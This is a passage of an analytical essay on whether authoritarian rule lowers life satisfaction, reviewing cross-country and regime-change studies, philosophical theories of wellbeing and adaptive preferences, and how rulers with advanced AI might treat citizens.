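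To isolate the effect of the regime, we would have to see the same country at the same time under a different government. Researchers approximate this by comparing otherwise similar countries or by following countries whose regime changes. The regime's own effect matters because advanced AI could make people rich under any kind of government. If Chinese people are satisfied mainly because they have become richer, they might be at least as satisfied in an equally rich free society.

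### Comparisons between countries

On a simple comparison, people in democracies are much more satisfied. *Democracy and Citizens' Happiness* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.68 between countries' ladder scores for 2020 and their scores on the Democracy Index, the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 rating.

Democracy used to correlate more strongly with happiness and life satisfaction. *Happiness and Democracy, 1972-2008* (Inglehart and Ponarin, 2013) found a correlation of 0.81 between democracy and a combined index of the two across 42 countries in the 1980s. Around 1990 dozens of countries became much more democratic, but their people became only slightly happier, if at all. By 1995 the correlation between democracy and happiness had fallen from about 0.7 to 0.25. The correlation between democracy and life satisfaction fell from 0.7–0.8 to below 0.5.

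New democracies have not become as happy as the old ones, which suggests that democracy does not quickly make people happy. Inglehart and Ponarin think much of the earlier correlation between democracy and happiness arose because contented people help a democracy survive, while authoritarian regimes are most likely to collapse where people are unhappy. They still expect democracy to make people happier in the long run, because it gives them more choice over their lives.

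Democracies also tend to be rich, and their advantage in happiness often shrinks or disappears when researchers compare countries with similar incomes. The World Database of Happiness's *Correlational findings* summarises Heinz Welsch's 2002 study of 54 countries. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of civil liberties was associated with 0.07 points more happiness on a four-point scale. After Welsch accounted for income and other factors, the figure was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

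*Is It Culture or Democracy?* (Dorn, Fischer and colleagues, 2007) had better data on income and found a result more favourable to democracy. It used answers from 25,937 people in 28 countries in 1998, counting East and West Germany separately, and accounted for household income, religion, employment, marriage and the country's main language. One extra point on a seven-point democracy scale raised the chance that someone on a low income was "very happy" by nearly 3 percentage points, as much as an extra $7,000 a year did. The effect was larger in countries that had been democratic for at least a decade.

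However, when Dorn and colleagues also accounted for inflation or economic growth, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study also included no closed autocracies. The least democratic of its 28 countries was Russia under Boris Yeltsin, which held competitive elections, so applying the result to China means extrapolating well beyond the data.

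Newer studies with more countries mostly find that democracy has a positive effect on life satisfaction. *Varieties of democracy and life satisfaction* covers 103 countries in the 2010s and finds a modest association for most of the kinds of democracy that V-Dem measures. *The impact of varieties of democracy on subjective well-being* covers 144 countries from 2005 to 2020 and finds that democracy raises life satisfaction even after correcting for the possibility that satisfied people make countries democratic. But the correction relies on statistical patterns in the same data instead of an outside event, so it depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

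### Income and competent government

Democracies also tend to have more honest and capable officials. In 2008 John Helliwell and Haifang Huang looked separately at how well governments deliver services, enforce the law and control corruption, and at how much say citizens have in politics. Competent government was more closely related to life satisfaction overall, especially in poorer countries, while political voice mattered more in richer ones. This may help explain why people in a well-administered authoritarian state can be more satisfied than people in a chaotic democracy.

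Comparing only countries with similar incomes and equally good officials can hide part of democracy's effect, because democracy may improve both. Suppose democracy raises average satisfaction by 0.5 points. Of that, 0.3 comes from making people richer and healthier, and 0.2 comes from their enjoyment of being free. A researcher who compares only equally rich and healthy countries will find an effect of just 0.2 points.

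There is good evidence that democracy brings such benefits. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. Temkin Yedwab and colleagues found that countries with better democratic institutions score higher on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, though they caution that satisfaction doesn't always rise with it.

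If authoritarian rule makes people less satisfied by lowering their incomes, that effect is probably small. Angus Deaton found in 2008 that people in a country with twice the income per person score about 0.6 of a point higher on the 0-to-10 life satisfaction ladder. On that estimate, 20 per cent more income would add only about 0.15 of a point. Some of the extra income in democracies may also come from rich democracies trading more freely with each other and imposing sanctions on authoritarian rivals. An authoritarian state that led the world would not have that disadvantage.

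The smaller estimates may even be the right ones for a future with advanced AI. If AI would make a country equally rich under either regime, we need to know how much the regime affects life satisfaction when countries are equally rich.

### Countries that change regime

Following the same countries over time avoids many of these problems, because culture and geography change little from year to year. *Impact of Episodes of Regime Transformation on Subjective Well-Being* (Prati, 2024) used Gallup's ladder scores for 166 countries from 2005 to 2021. In that period there were 22 changes from democracy to autocracy and 18 from autocracy to democracy. Prati compared the countries that changed with others that had not, and accounted for income per person.

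Neither losing democracy nor gaining it had a clear effect on life evaluations. Five years after a democracy broke down, they were 0.03 of a point lower than expected, with a 95 per cent range from 0.51 lower to 0.45 higher. Three years after a country became democratic, they were 0.18 higher. That was the only statistically significant result among 22 yearly estimates, and chance alone would produce about one. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a loss of half a point. Many recent breakdowns also left countries with unfair elections rather than a system like China's.

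Waterschoot and Ryan (2026), in *The Impact of Democracy on People's Well-Being through Enhanced Autonomy*, also found a much stronger link between democracy and wellbeing when comparing countries than when following them over time. Across 33 European countries, a Democracy Index score one standard deviation higher went with life satisfaction 0.81 standard deviations higher, though the analysis did not account for national income. In 57 countries surveyed two or three times between 2005 and 2022, changes in the index were only weakly related to changes in wellbeing.

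People's life satisfaction was more closely tied to how democratic they thought their country was than to its democracy rating. Waterschoot and Ryan argue that people who feel they live in a democracy feel freer to run their own lives and are therefore more satisfied. But in their European data, the measure of this feeling was how satisfied people said they were with the way democracy worked. The link may arise simply because people who are content with their lives are also more content with their government.

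Regime changes may also take decades to affect people. In *Democracy Does Cause Happiness*, Loriente (2025) therefore used surveys from more than 100 countries to count how many years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six. This allows comparisons between, say, a Pole who spent most of her adult life under communism and a younger one who did not, while adjusting for age and year of birth. People whose lifetime exposure to democracy was one standard deviation higher had life satisfaction 0.159 standard deviations higher, or roughly 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Democracy before a person's birth was not related to their life satisfaction in this way, as one would expect if the effect comes from living under democracy.

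This is some of the best evidence that authoritarian rule does lasting harm, but it has weaknesses. In Loriente's main results, people with more years of democracy have higher incomes and better health, but a separate analysis in the same paper shows the opposite for lifetime exposure. The effect on life satisfaction remains when Loriente leaves out Europe, but the effects on income and on people's sense of freedom do not.

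### East Germany

East Germany would be a useful test because it shared a language and much of its culture with democratic West Germany, but no comparable survey measured life satisfaction there before the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. The German Socio-Economic Panel first interviewed East Germans in June 1990, three months after they voted in a free election and just before they adopted the West German mark.

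East Germans' average satisfaction was then about 6.6 out of 10, compared with about 7.3 in the West. It fell to about 6.0 in 1991 and recovered most of the loss by the end of the decade. East Germans still had political freedom in 1991, but many had lost their jobs as factories that could not compete with Western ones closed. Unemployment rose from almost nothing to more than 10 per cent within a couple of years. Paul Frijters and colleagues later attributed a little over a third of the recovery to higher household incomes.

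The effects of communist rule may have outlasted it. In 1998, after eight years under the same constitution, 9 per cent of East Germans called themselves very happy in the survey that Dorn and colleagues used, compared with 18 per cent of West Germans. But unemployment in the East was still about twice the Western rate. The gap in life satisfaction has since shrunk to a few tenths of a point. Reunification came with huge payments from West Germany, so East Germans had a much easier transition than anyone else in the former Soviet bloc.

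### Russia and its neighbours

The series for Russia is longer and begins under Soviet rule. *Understanding the Russian Malaise* (Inglehart, Foa and colleagues, 2013) reports the share of people who were satisfied with their lives.

| Year | Satisfied | Conditions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 76% | One-party rule and economic stagnation |
| 1990 | 44% | Political opening and growing shortages |
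| 1995 | 28% | Competitive elections and economic collapse |
| 2000 | 34% | Early recovery from the 1998 financial crisis |
| 2005 | 60% | Fast growth and shrinking political freedom |
| 2011 | 69% | Higher incomes under authoritarian rule |

The 1981 figure comes only from Tambov, a region south-east of Moscow that Soviet researchers regarded as typical of Russia. When Inglehart and colleagues surveyed both in 1995, Tambov and Russia ranked next to each other among 65 societies.

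Russians' life satisfaction fell as they gained political freedom and rose as they lost it, but it also closely followed the economy. During the transition, real incomes fell to less than half their earlier level and life expectancy dropped by several years. *Does Money Buy Happiness in Unhappy Russia?* attributes the later rise in satisfaction to the whole country's recovery from the 1998 crisis, because changes in individual households' wealth could not explain it.

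Two-thirds of the fall came before the Soviet Union broke up. Inglehart (2015) suggests that a steep drop in wellbeing may be a sign that a regime is about to collapse. Alternatively, Russians may have become more honest. Someone who told an interviewer in 1981 that life was good might have felt free to complain in 1990, after Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship. Greater honesty is less likely to explain the further fall between 1990 and 1995, because people had already been criticising the government openly for several years.

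Many Russians also lost beliefs that had given their lives meaning. Inglehart and colleagues think this further reduced their wellbeing, and note that people in Russia and other former communist countries turned to religion in unusually large numbers. The drop in wellbeing lasted longest for people who had already started their careers. According to *Set-Point Theory and Societal Collapse* (2018), Russians who were in mid-life when communism collapsed never fully regained their earlier wellbeing.

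Hungary had a gentler transition, but satisfaction fell there too, from 6.93 out of 10 in 1982 to 6.03 in 1991 and 5.69 in 1999. IZA World of Labor's *The happiness gap between transition and non-transition countries* describes how output fell across the region while unemployment, inequality and deaths rose. Satisfaction later recovered both in Russia, which became authoritarian again, and in Poland, which became a democracy and joined the European Union. Growth returned under both kinds of government, so prosperity explains the recovery better than the type of regime does.

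Even the war in Ukraine has not reversed the pattern in Russia. Malkova, in *Russians' wellbeing levels surge in face of war, sanctions and repression*, reports on a study by Sinikka Parviainen and William Pyle, who used a long-running household survey. They found that Russians' satisfaction with their own circumstances had reached its highest level in a decade. Military spending had pushed up wages for many workers. Some people may also have become more afraid to complain, and the survey could not include the soldiers who had died.

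### Hong Kong

Hong Kong lost much of its political freedom without an economic collapse as severe as Russia's. It had never been a full democracy, but it had a free press, independent courts and a lively opposition. Mass protests began in June 2019 over a plan to allow extradition to mainland China. In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law. Under that law, the authorities jailed opposition leaders, and newspapers critical of the government closed.

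Hong Kong's three-year average in the World Happiness Report barely moved. It fell from 5.51 in 2017–2019 to 5.32 in 2021–2023, then rose to 5.57 in 2023–2025, slightly above its level before the crackdown.

The protests seem to have done more harm to people's mental health. Michael Ni and colleagues, who had followed a group of Hong Kong adults since 2009, estimated that 11 per cent had probable depression during the 2019 unrest, compared with about 2 per cent before 2014. The pandemic and a deep recession followed almost immediately, so the dip in life evaluations can't all be due to the new law. The later rise may partly reflect the end of pandemic restrictions.

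Many of the unhappiest people may have left Hong Kong. More than 150,000 have moved to Britain on a visa it created for Hong Kongers, and others have gone to Canada, Taiwan and Australia. But if 3 per cent of the population left and had rated their lives at 4 on average, their departure would have raised Hong Kong's score by only about 0.05. Fear could have raised the score more, since people now have more reason to be careful with interviewers.

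Taken at face value, the scores suggest that most people's overall satisfaction with their lives can survive a severe loss of political freedom. They don't show how the people who cared most about that freedom now feel.

### Political values within China

If political freedom matters mainly to those who want it, people in China who hold liberal values should be less satisfied than those who support the system. The evidence on this is thin and mostly indirect. Liza Steele and Scott Lynch analysed World Values Survey data from 1990 to 2007 and found that individual circumstances had become more important to Chinese people's happiness and life satisfaction. That could eventually make restrictions on personal choice more damaging to satisfaction, but the circumstances included income and health as well as freedom.

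Belief in the official ideology may make some people more satisfied. Inglehart and colleagues found that, in lower-middle-income countries, 42 per cent of the people who were satisfied with their lives although God was unimportant to them were Chinese. They suspect that communism gives these Chinese respondents a sense of purpose. But most Chinese people are not religious, so a survey would find many satisfied people in China who aren't religious even if none of them believed in communism.

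In a 2022 poll for the Alliance of Democracies, a Danish foundation, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents called their country democratic, compared with 49 per cent of Americans. If Waterschoot and Ryan are right that the feeling of living in a democracy matters more than the institutions, this belief could keep authoritarian rule from making Chinese people less satisfied. Some of the respondents were probably insincere, though, given how many people in the list experiments overstated their support for the political system.

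### The wish to leave

Surveys of whether people want to emigrate offer another way to compare regimes. Someone can be fairly satisfied at home and still think life would be better elsewhere. Gallup found that 20 per cent of Russians wanted to move abroad permanently in 2018, including 44 per cent of those aged 15 to 29. In the same period, Russians' average life evaluation was close to the middle of the world ranking.

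However, some people also want to leave democracies, and some want to move to authoritarian states. About one American in five told Gallup in 2025 that they would like to leave permanently. In Gallup's early surveys, Saudi Arabia was among the countries that would have gained most, relative to their population, if everyone who wanted to migrate had done so. Most of these would-be migrants were presumably attracted by Saudi wages rather than the country's politics. The United States has been the most popular destination for years, but it is both rich and free, so its popularity alone doesn't show that people are moving for political freedom.

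The strongest evidence comes from states that had to stop people leaving. About 2.7 million of East Germany's roughly 18 million people left between 1949 and 1961, before the government built the Berlin Wall. West Germany was richer, so not all of them left for political reasons. But people who risk being shot at a border think they have a lot to gain, and an average satisfaction score of 6 or 7 would not show this.

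### How large is the effect?

The table compares the estimated effects of regimes with those of income, economic upheaval and war. The Syrian figures come from Gallup's annual surveys, in which the average fell from 5.3 in 2008 to 2.7 in 2013, two years after the civil war began. The scales differ slightly, and the estimates for Hungary and Syria are simple before-and-after changes.

| Change | Effect on life evaluation (points) |
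|---|---|
| Democracy breaks down, five years later (Prati) | −0.03 (range −0.51 to 0.45) |
| Country becomes democratic, three years later (Prati) | +0.18 (range 0.03 to 0.33) |
| One standard deviation more exposure to democracy over a lifetime (Loriente) | About +0.4 |
| Income per person doubles (Deaton) | About +0.6 |
| Communism ends in Hungary, 1982–1999 (Inglehart and colleagues) | −1.2 |
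| Civil war in Syria, 2008–2013 (Gallup) | −2.6 |

A plausible estimate is that ordinary authoritarian rule lowers average life satisfaction by between zero and half a point, after accounting for income. Half a point would be less than the gain from doubling a country's income and about a fifth of the fall in Syria. If the neutral point is 2, that loss would remove about a tenth of the value of life for people who would otherwise be at the American average of 6.82.

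This estimate covers authoritarian states that keep the peace and run the economy tolerably well. Syria's civil war began after an authoritarian government shot at people demanding reform, so treating the war as separate from the regime makes authoritarian rule look less harmful than it was. The same applies to Mao's famine. A regime that nobody can remove may lower its people's satisfaction only slightly in a normal year but greatly when its rulers make a terrible decision.

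## Can a satisfied life under oppression still be a bad one?

Estimates of how much authoritarian rule lowers life satisfaction count only the harms that change how people rate their lives. A woman who has never voted in a free election or read an uncensored newspaper may not miss either, and then her rating won't reflect their absence. Many philosophers think she could still be worse off without them. If they are right, satisfaction is not a fair guide to how good a life is, and the argument fails at its fourth step even if everyone answers honestly.

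### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists think it goes well if the person living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists think some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

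Take a retired railway engineer in Chengdu who has a decent pension, old friends and grandchildren nearby. He has no say in who governs him and doesn't mind. A hedonist would say the engineer's life is going well if his days are pleasant, and that censorship harms him only if it makes them less pleasant. A hedonist would therefore rather know how he felt yesterday than how he rates his life.

A desire theorist will also think the engineer is doing well, because he has what he wants. But some desire theorists count only the desires people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He turns down work as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. He gets what he wants, but he might have had a better life outside the monastery. The engineer may also not know what other lives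 would be like.

An objective list theorist whose list includes autonomy or political participation will think the engineer lacks something valuable, however happy he is. Most lists also include friendship, family and achievements such as the railways he built, so he still has much of what makes a life go well.

Life satisfaction surveys fit best with a desire theory of wellbeing. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that judging wellbeing by life satisfaction amounts to judging it by people's desires about their lives as a whole, and rejects this view of wellbeing as implausible. Hedonists and objective list theorists can still use satisfaction scores, but only as indirect evidence of pleasure or of goods like health and friendship.

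### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to raise a problem for anyone who judges societies by how well they satisfy people's wants. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, but since he no longer wants them, keeping him away from them seems to do him no harm. Elster called wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences.

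Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, objects that Elster's definition of adaptive preferences covers too much. Children want to fly like birds and later give up the idea, and Nussbaum gave up hoping to become the best opera singer in the world. These people adjusted to what was possible and are probably better off for it. A peasant who never thinks of asking for political equality is different, because people have a right to equality. To tell the two cases apart, we need a view about what people are owed.

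Nussbaum therefore proposes a list of central capabilities, or real opportunities to do and be certain things. The list includes health, bodily safety, education, property and political liberty. If people have learned from habit not to want one of these, she does not treat that as a reason to deny it to them.

In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) was more concerned with people who have never had much. He imagines someone who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied because of religion, political propaganda or cultural pressure. It is hard to believe that this person is doing well just because they feel content. Nussbaum describes one of Sen's real examples, a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 45.6 per cent called their health ill or indifferent. Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows were usually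 worse fed and in worse health.

People can adapt to political subjection in the same way. Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, wrote from a British prison that the British had treated India like a country house and kept Indians in the servants' quarters. He was surprised that most Indians had accepted this as natural and hoped at best for promotion within the household.

### How far people adapt

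Satisfaction scores can help detect bad conditions because people often adapt to such conditions only a little. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People became less satisfied when they fell into poverty, with larger drops for deeper poverty, and their satisfaction stayed low for as long as they remained poor. The long slumps in satisfaction in Russia after communism and in China after the mass layoffs fit the same pattern.

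All these people had known something better, and poor Germans could also see that their neighbours had more. Someone born into deprivation, among equally deprived people, may have nothing better to compare it with. Much of the evidence about such people concerns health in India, where those with better health care often report more illness. In 2018, Kerala residents reported 294 illnesses per 1,000 people, compared with 79 in India as a whole, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*. Yet Kerala has one of the highest life expectancies in the country. Sen points out that Bihar, which has poor health services, would seem healthier than both Kerala and the United States if we relied on self-reported illness.

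This is partly because educated people who see doctors learn what is wrong with them. Kerala's population is also older. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri 2018) compared what Indians reported with medical tests of the same people, and found that self-reports greatly understated high blood pressure and lung disease. But high blood pressure often has no symptoms, whereas people can tell that they dislike their life without seeing a doctor. Onur and Velamuri also note that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality well. A life satisfaction score is more like such a rating than like a report of a particular disease.

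Even a real rise in satisfaction may not mean that a person feels better. A prisoner who rated life at 2 in the first year and 5 in the tenth may have found friends and routines, and may now suffer less. Or the prisoner may be as miserable as ever, and have only stopped comparing prison with life outside. A hedonist should count only the first change as an improvement.

Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns repeats Serene Khader's warning that observers may mistake a lack of options for a lack of ambition, overlook a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. A teacher in Hanoi who avoids politics may want freedom as much as anyone, but care more about keeping her job and paying for her daughter's schooling. Robeyns thinks adaptation is real,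 and cites a British study in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds chose to stay in education. But she also cites David Clark's conclusion that evidence for it in poor countries is limited.

It is harder to tell whether people adapt to losing political freedom. If satisfaction in Hong Kong hardly changed after the crackdown, people there may have got used to the loss, or most of them may never have relied much on political freedom for their happiness, and the scores would be the same either way.

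Nussbaum offers a way to tell a mere habit from a preference people have good reason to hold. People who move from the city to the country may come to prefer the country, and then prefer the city again if they move back. But women who learn to read don't want to become illiterate again. She believes political liberty is like literacy in that people who have had it don't want to give it up.

Russia does not fit this view easily. In 2018, 66 per cent of Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they regretted the collapse of the Soviet Union, and many of them had lived under both systems. They may have missed job security and national prestige rather than one-party rule, but experiencing political freedom did not make most of them glad that the old system had gone.

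### When should we overrule people's own verdicts?

Some people find the objection disrespectful. If the engineer in Chengdu says his life is good, it seems arrogant for a foreign philosopher to tell him he is mistaken. Nussbaum takes this complaint seriously, because critics have accused feminists of brainwashing women who were content with traditional roles. She answers in part that governments should give people opportunities without forcing anyone to use them, so a woman with the right to work can still choose to stay at home.

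That answers the charge of coercion, but the engineer could still resent the judgement. A better answer is that we can respect people's judgement without giving every verdict the same weight. We trust a patient's choice of treatment less if the doctor has hidden the side effects. Nussbaum argues that people's political judgements are more reliable when they can learn about the world and are free from intimidation and desperate need. The philosopher L. W. Sumner includes a similar condition in his theory of wellbeing. He holds that being happy with your life makes it go well only if you are adequately informed and your values are your own.

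Censorship seems to affect what people in China think. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave some university students in Beijing free software to bypass the government's internet filter. Nearly half never used it, and the others seldom read foreign news. But when the researchers also spent a few months rewarding students for answering quiz questions about foreign news, the students kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They came to trust the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy.

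These students might still have been satisfied with their own lives. Learning about the Tiananmen massacre would not make the engineer enjoy his grandchildren's company any less. Censorship undermines his judgment of his own life only to the extent that the missing facts would change it. They might change it if he rates his life highly because he wrongly thinks that foreigners are much poorer, or if officials have hidden the fact that his drinking water is poisonous.

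*Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* points out that the more we sort people's attitudes into sound and flawed ones, the harder it is to claim that individuals have the final say about their own wellbeing. People in free countries also have false beliefs, and advertisers try to shape what they want. It therefore makes more sense to reduce the weight we give a censored person's verdict on their life than to ignore it.

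### Manufactured contentment

The contented people discussed so far adapted to their circumstances without anyone planning it. A government could also try to make people content by deceiving them or changing what they want.

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) presents a thought experiment about deception in which neuroscientists could put you in a tank and give you any experiences you liked. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not remember entering the tank. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. In a later version, he describes someone who never finds out that their family and colleagues only pretend to love and admire them. Few parents would want such a life for their child.

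The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* cites two studies in which 84 and 71 per cent of people said they would not plug into the machine. But a third of those who refused in the first study had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. People may also prefer the life they already have. When Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along, about half wanted to stay. When he told them that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten wanted to stay.

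Propaganda resembles a weak experience machine. A citizen may be proud of a leader he wrongly believes is honest, or of a war he wrongly believes his country is winning. That part of his happiness rests on a falsehood, but the rest usually doesn't. The engineer, for example, has real friends, and trains run on the track he laid.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes the more thorough method of changing what people want. The World State grows its citizens in bottles and stunts most of them to fit the work they will do. It gives lower-caste infants electric shocks to make them hate books and flowers, and plays slogans to children while they sleep. Adults have secure jobs, casual sex and a pleasant drug called soma, and almost all of them are happy. The rulers exile the unhappy few to islands.

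The experience machine is mainly a problem for hedonists. A desire theorist can reply that someone in the machine who wants to write a novel doesn't actually write one. *The Experience Machine* (Bramble 2016) questions whether desire theorists avoid the problem so easily. The reply fails for Huxley's World State, because its citizens do get what they want. On a simple desire theory, changing people's desires to match what they have is as good as satisfying the desires they started with.

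Even a worker who learned about Shakespeare and free elections might still prefer soma, because the state has changed what he cares about as well as what he knows. To explain what is wrong with his life, we need either Sumner's requirement that people's values be their own or a list of goods he lacks, such as knowledge, deep love and the freedom to choose how to live.

Nussbaum doubts that a government can completely remake people. Persuasion can't stop a hungry person from being hungry, and for this reason she expects regimes that deny people health, security or liberty to be unstable. The rulers in Huxley's *Brave New World* avoid this problem by altering people before birth. No present-day government can do that on the same scale, though advanced AI might make it more feasible.

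### Worse than it feels, or not worth living?

A contented life can be worse than it feels and still be worth living. An authoritarian future would be as bad as extinction or worse only if such lives weren't worth living. The table shows what each theory implies about the engineer and about a happy citizen of the World State.

| Theory | The engineer in Chengdu | The World State citizen |
|---|---|---|
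| Hedonism | As good as it feels | As good as it feels |
| Desire theory (actual wants) | Good | Very good |
| Desire theory (informed wants) | Good, unless the facts would change what he wants | Good, if the conditioning would survive the facts |
| Objective list | Somewhat worse than it feels | Much worse than it feels |
| Sumner's theory | Good, if the facts would not change his verdict | The happiness counts for little or nothing |

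Most versions of the objection support only the weaker claim. Sen calls happiness valuable but denies that it is the only thing of value. Someone can fall far short of doing well and still have a life worth living. Nussbaum intends her list to show what governments owe their citizens, and a government can owe people a vote even if their lives are worth living without one. Breakey says in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few critics of adaptive preferences think we should disregard them entirely.

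If the neutral point is 2, the lack of political freedom would have to take about four points off the average Chinese life to make it not worth living. That is more than the gap between the American and Egyptian averages. Anyone who thinks a lack of political freedom does that much harm must also accept that most people who have ever lived would have been better off never existing, since very few of them were politically free.

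Nozick wrote that plugging into the experience machine would be "a kind of suicide". Even taken literally, this would make life in the tank as bad as death, but no worse. He also said explicitly that he was asking whether the machine would give people the best possible life, not whether it would be preferable to something as bad as a life of torture.

Sumner's theory comes closest to supporting the stronger claim. If happiness that comes from conditioning counts for nothing, the World State citizen's pleasures add nothing to his life, but pains such as toothache still make it worse. His life would then be slightly worse than no life at all, even if he had a thousand happy hours for every painful one. Most people will find this hard to believe. It seems more reasonable to give his happiness less weight. If each happy hour counted for half as much, he would still have the equivalent of 500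 happy hours for every painful one.

Someone who thinks engineered happiness is worthless has a strong reason to fear a future like the one in Huxley's *Brave New World*. This concern applies much less to China today, where people's enjoyment of food, friends and children owes little to government propaganda.

Adaptation supports the stronger claim more directly when it hides suffering. Sen's overworked and sick labourer may call life satisfactory because nobody in the village has ever had a better one, and still be in pain for most of the day. For a hedonist, that life could be below the neutral point whatever the labourer tells an interviewer. Asking people how they felt yesterday is a better way to detect such suffering than asking about their life as a whole. China does fairly well on questions about yesterday's feelings, apart from stress, so this kind of hidden suffering is unlikely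 to be the norm there.

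## Would an authoritarian state with advanced AI treat people as today's do?

The people who answer today's surveys live under governments that still need them. China's rulers need people to build cars, pay taxes and serve in the army, and they have reason to fear mass unrest. The fifth step of the argument from life satisfaction assumes that an authoritarian state with advanced AI would treat people at least as well as such states do now. Whether it would depends on why rulers provide any welfare today, and whether those reasons would still apply if machines did most of the work and the policing.

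### Why rulers provide welfare

The economist Mancur Olson compared rulers to bandits. A bandit passing through a village takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. One who settles there and robs the same villagers every year does better by taking only part of the harvest, keeping other bandits away and perhaps digging an irrigation ditch, because he can take more from richer villagers.

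Selectorate theory is based on the idea that no ruler governs alone. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues use "selectorate" for the people with some say in choosing a leader, and "winning coalition" for those whose support keeps the leader in power. The winning coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy and a few hundred generals, officials and relatives in a dictatorship.

Suppose a ruler has $10 billion a year to spend on keeping the coalition loyal. If the coalition has 1,000 members, each can have $10 million, which would please them more than any new hospital. If it has 10 million members, each would get only $1,000, so the ruler does better to build hospitals and schools that all of them can use. The Independent Institute points out that a ruler with fewer people to pay off can also keep more of the money.

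If this theory were the whole explanation, China would provide much less welfare than it does. Very few people could remove Xi Jinping, but the government has extended basic health insurance to almost the whole population. By its own count, it also lifted nearly 100 million villagers out of extreme poverty between 2012 and 2020. China's leaders must have other reasons for providing welfare, such as the need for healthy workers, fear of revolt or a sincere wish to help.

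### Workers, taxes and soldiers

If AI systems and robots did most jobs, a government would lose little income when people were too ill or badly educated to work. Oil already gives some governments income that depends on few workers, so a ruler who controls it can grow rich while most of the population stays poor.

A leader facing a possible revolution can placate people with more public goods or restrict things that help them organise, such as a free press. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* that the choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, they find that governments funded by oil or foreign aid tend to respond to such threats by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian, while those that depend on their people's work tend to provide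 more public goods and become more democratic.

Oil-rich states still differ enormously in how they treat their people. Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the mid-1990s and gave it one of the highest incomes per person in Africa, but about three-quarters of its people were poor in 2006, the year the president's son bought a mansion in Malibu. Citizens of Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates, by contrast, have free health care and well-paid government jobs.

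The Gulf monarchies show that rulers can treat citizens well without needing much of their labour. But these rulers fear revolt. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and pay. The smaller Gulf states also have a lot of oil and few citizens to share it, and all of them treat migrant workers much worse than citizens. The Gulf monarchies are therefore a poor guide to how a ruler with no need to fear anyone would behave.

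A selfish ruler may still invest in whatever makes the economy more productive. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, models such a ruler and finds that a state can be too strong as well as too weak, because the ruler of a very strong state sets taxes so high that they stifle the economy. If AI did the work, the ruler could take nearly everything from ordinary people with little damage to output. Power stations and chip factories would be productive investments, but schools no longer would.

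Rulers also need soldiers and police who will follow orders. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army found other commanders who would do it, but a government can't survive if too many refuse. That October, security forces in Leipzig did not fire on about 70,000 demonstrators, and East Germany's government fell within weeks. An autonomous weapon would refuse such an order only if someone had designed it to, and the ruler would probably choose the designers.

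### Revolt and emigration

Rulers who fear revolt provide welfare partly because they don't know who their enemies are. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that when people hide their opinions, a dictator can't identify the few who would organise a protest, and so spends money on everyone to give moderates less reason to join.

In a hypothetical county of a million people, 1,000 would organise protests if they could. Spending $100 on each resident to win their goodwill would cost the government $100 million. If surveillance identified the 1,000, jailing them at $20,000 each would cost $20 million, and the government would no longer have to buy the goodwill of the rest.

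Xu tested this idea on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China approved in 2001. It began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Counties completed it at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had the system with changes in counties that did not have it yet. Once a county had the system, its government arrested more political activists. It spent more on security and less on welfare, farming and other public goods.

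This is worrying for the argument from life satisfaction, because it suggests that the benefits people now enjoy come partly from their government's ignorance. The counties did not adopt the system at random, though Xu used several methods to account for that. Most of the technology was also much cruder than modern AI. More importantly, the counties had limited budgets and had to choose between police and clinics, whereas a government made very rich by AI could afford both.

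Emigration gives rulers another reason to treat people well, since a country that loses its doctors and engineers becomes poorer. Automation would weaken this reason, but it could also make leaving easier. East Germany built the Berlin Wall because it was losing workers it needed. A ruler who didn't need workers might be glad to let discontented people leave. Those people would still need another country willing to take them, and no other country would exist under a world government.

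### Cheap generosity

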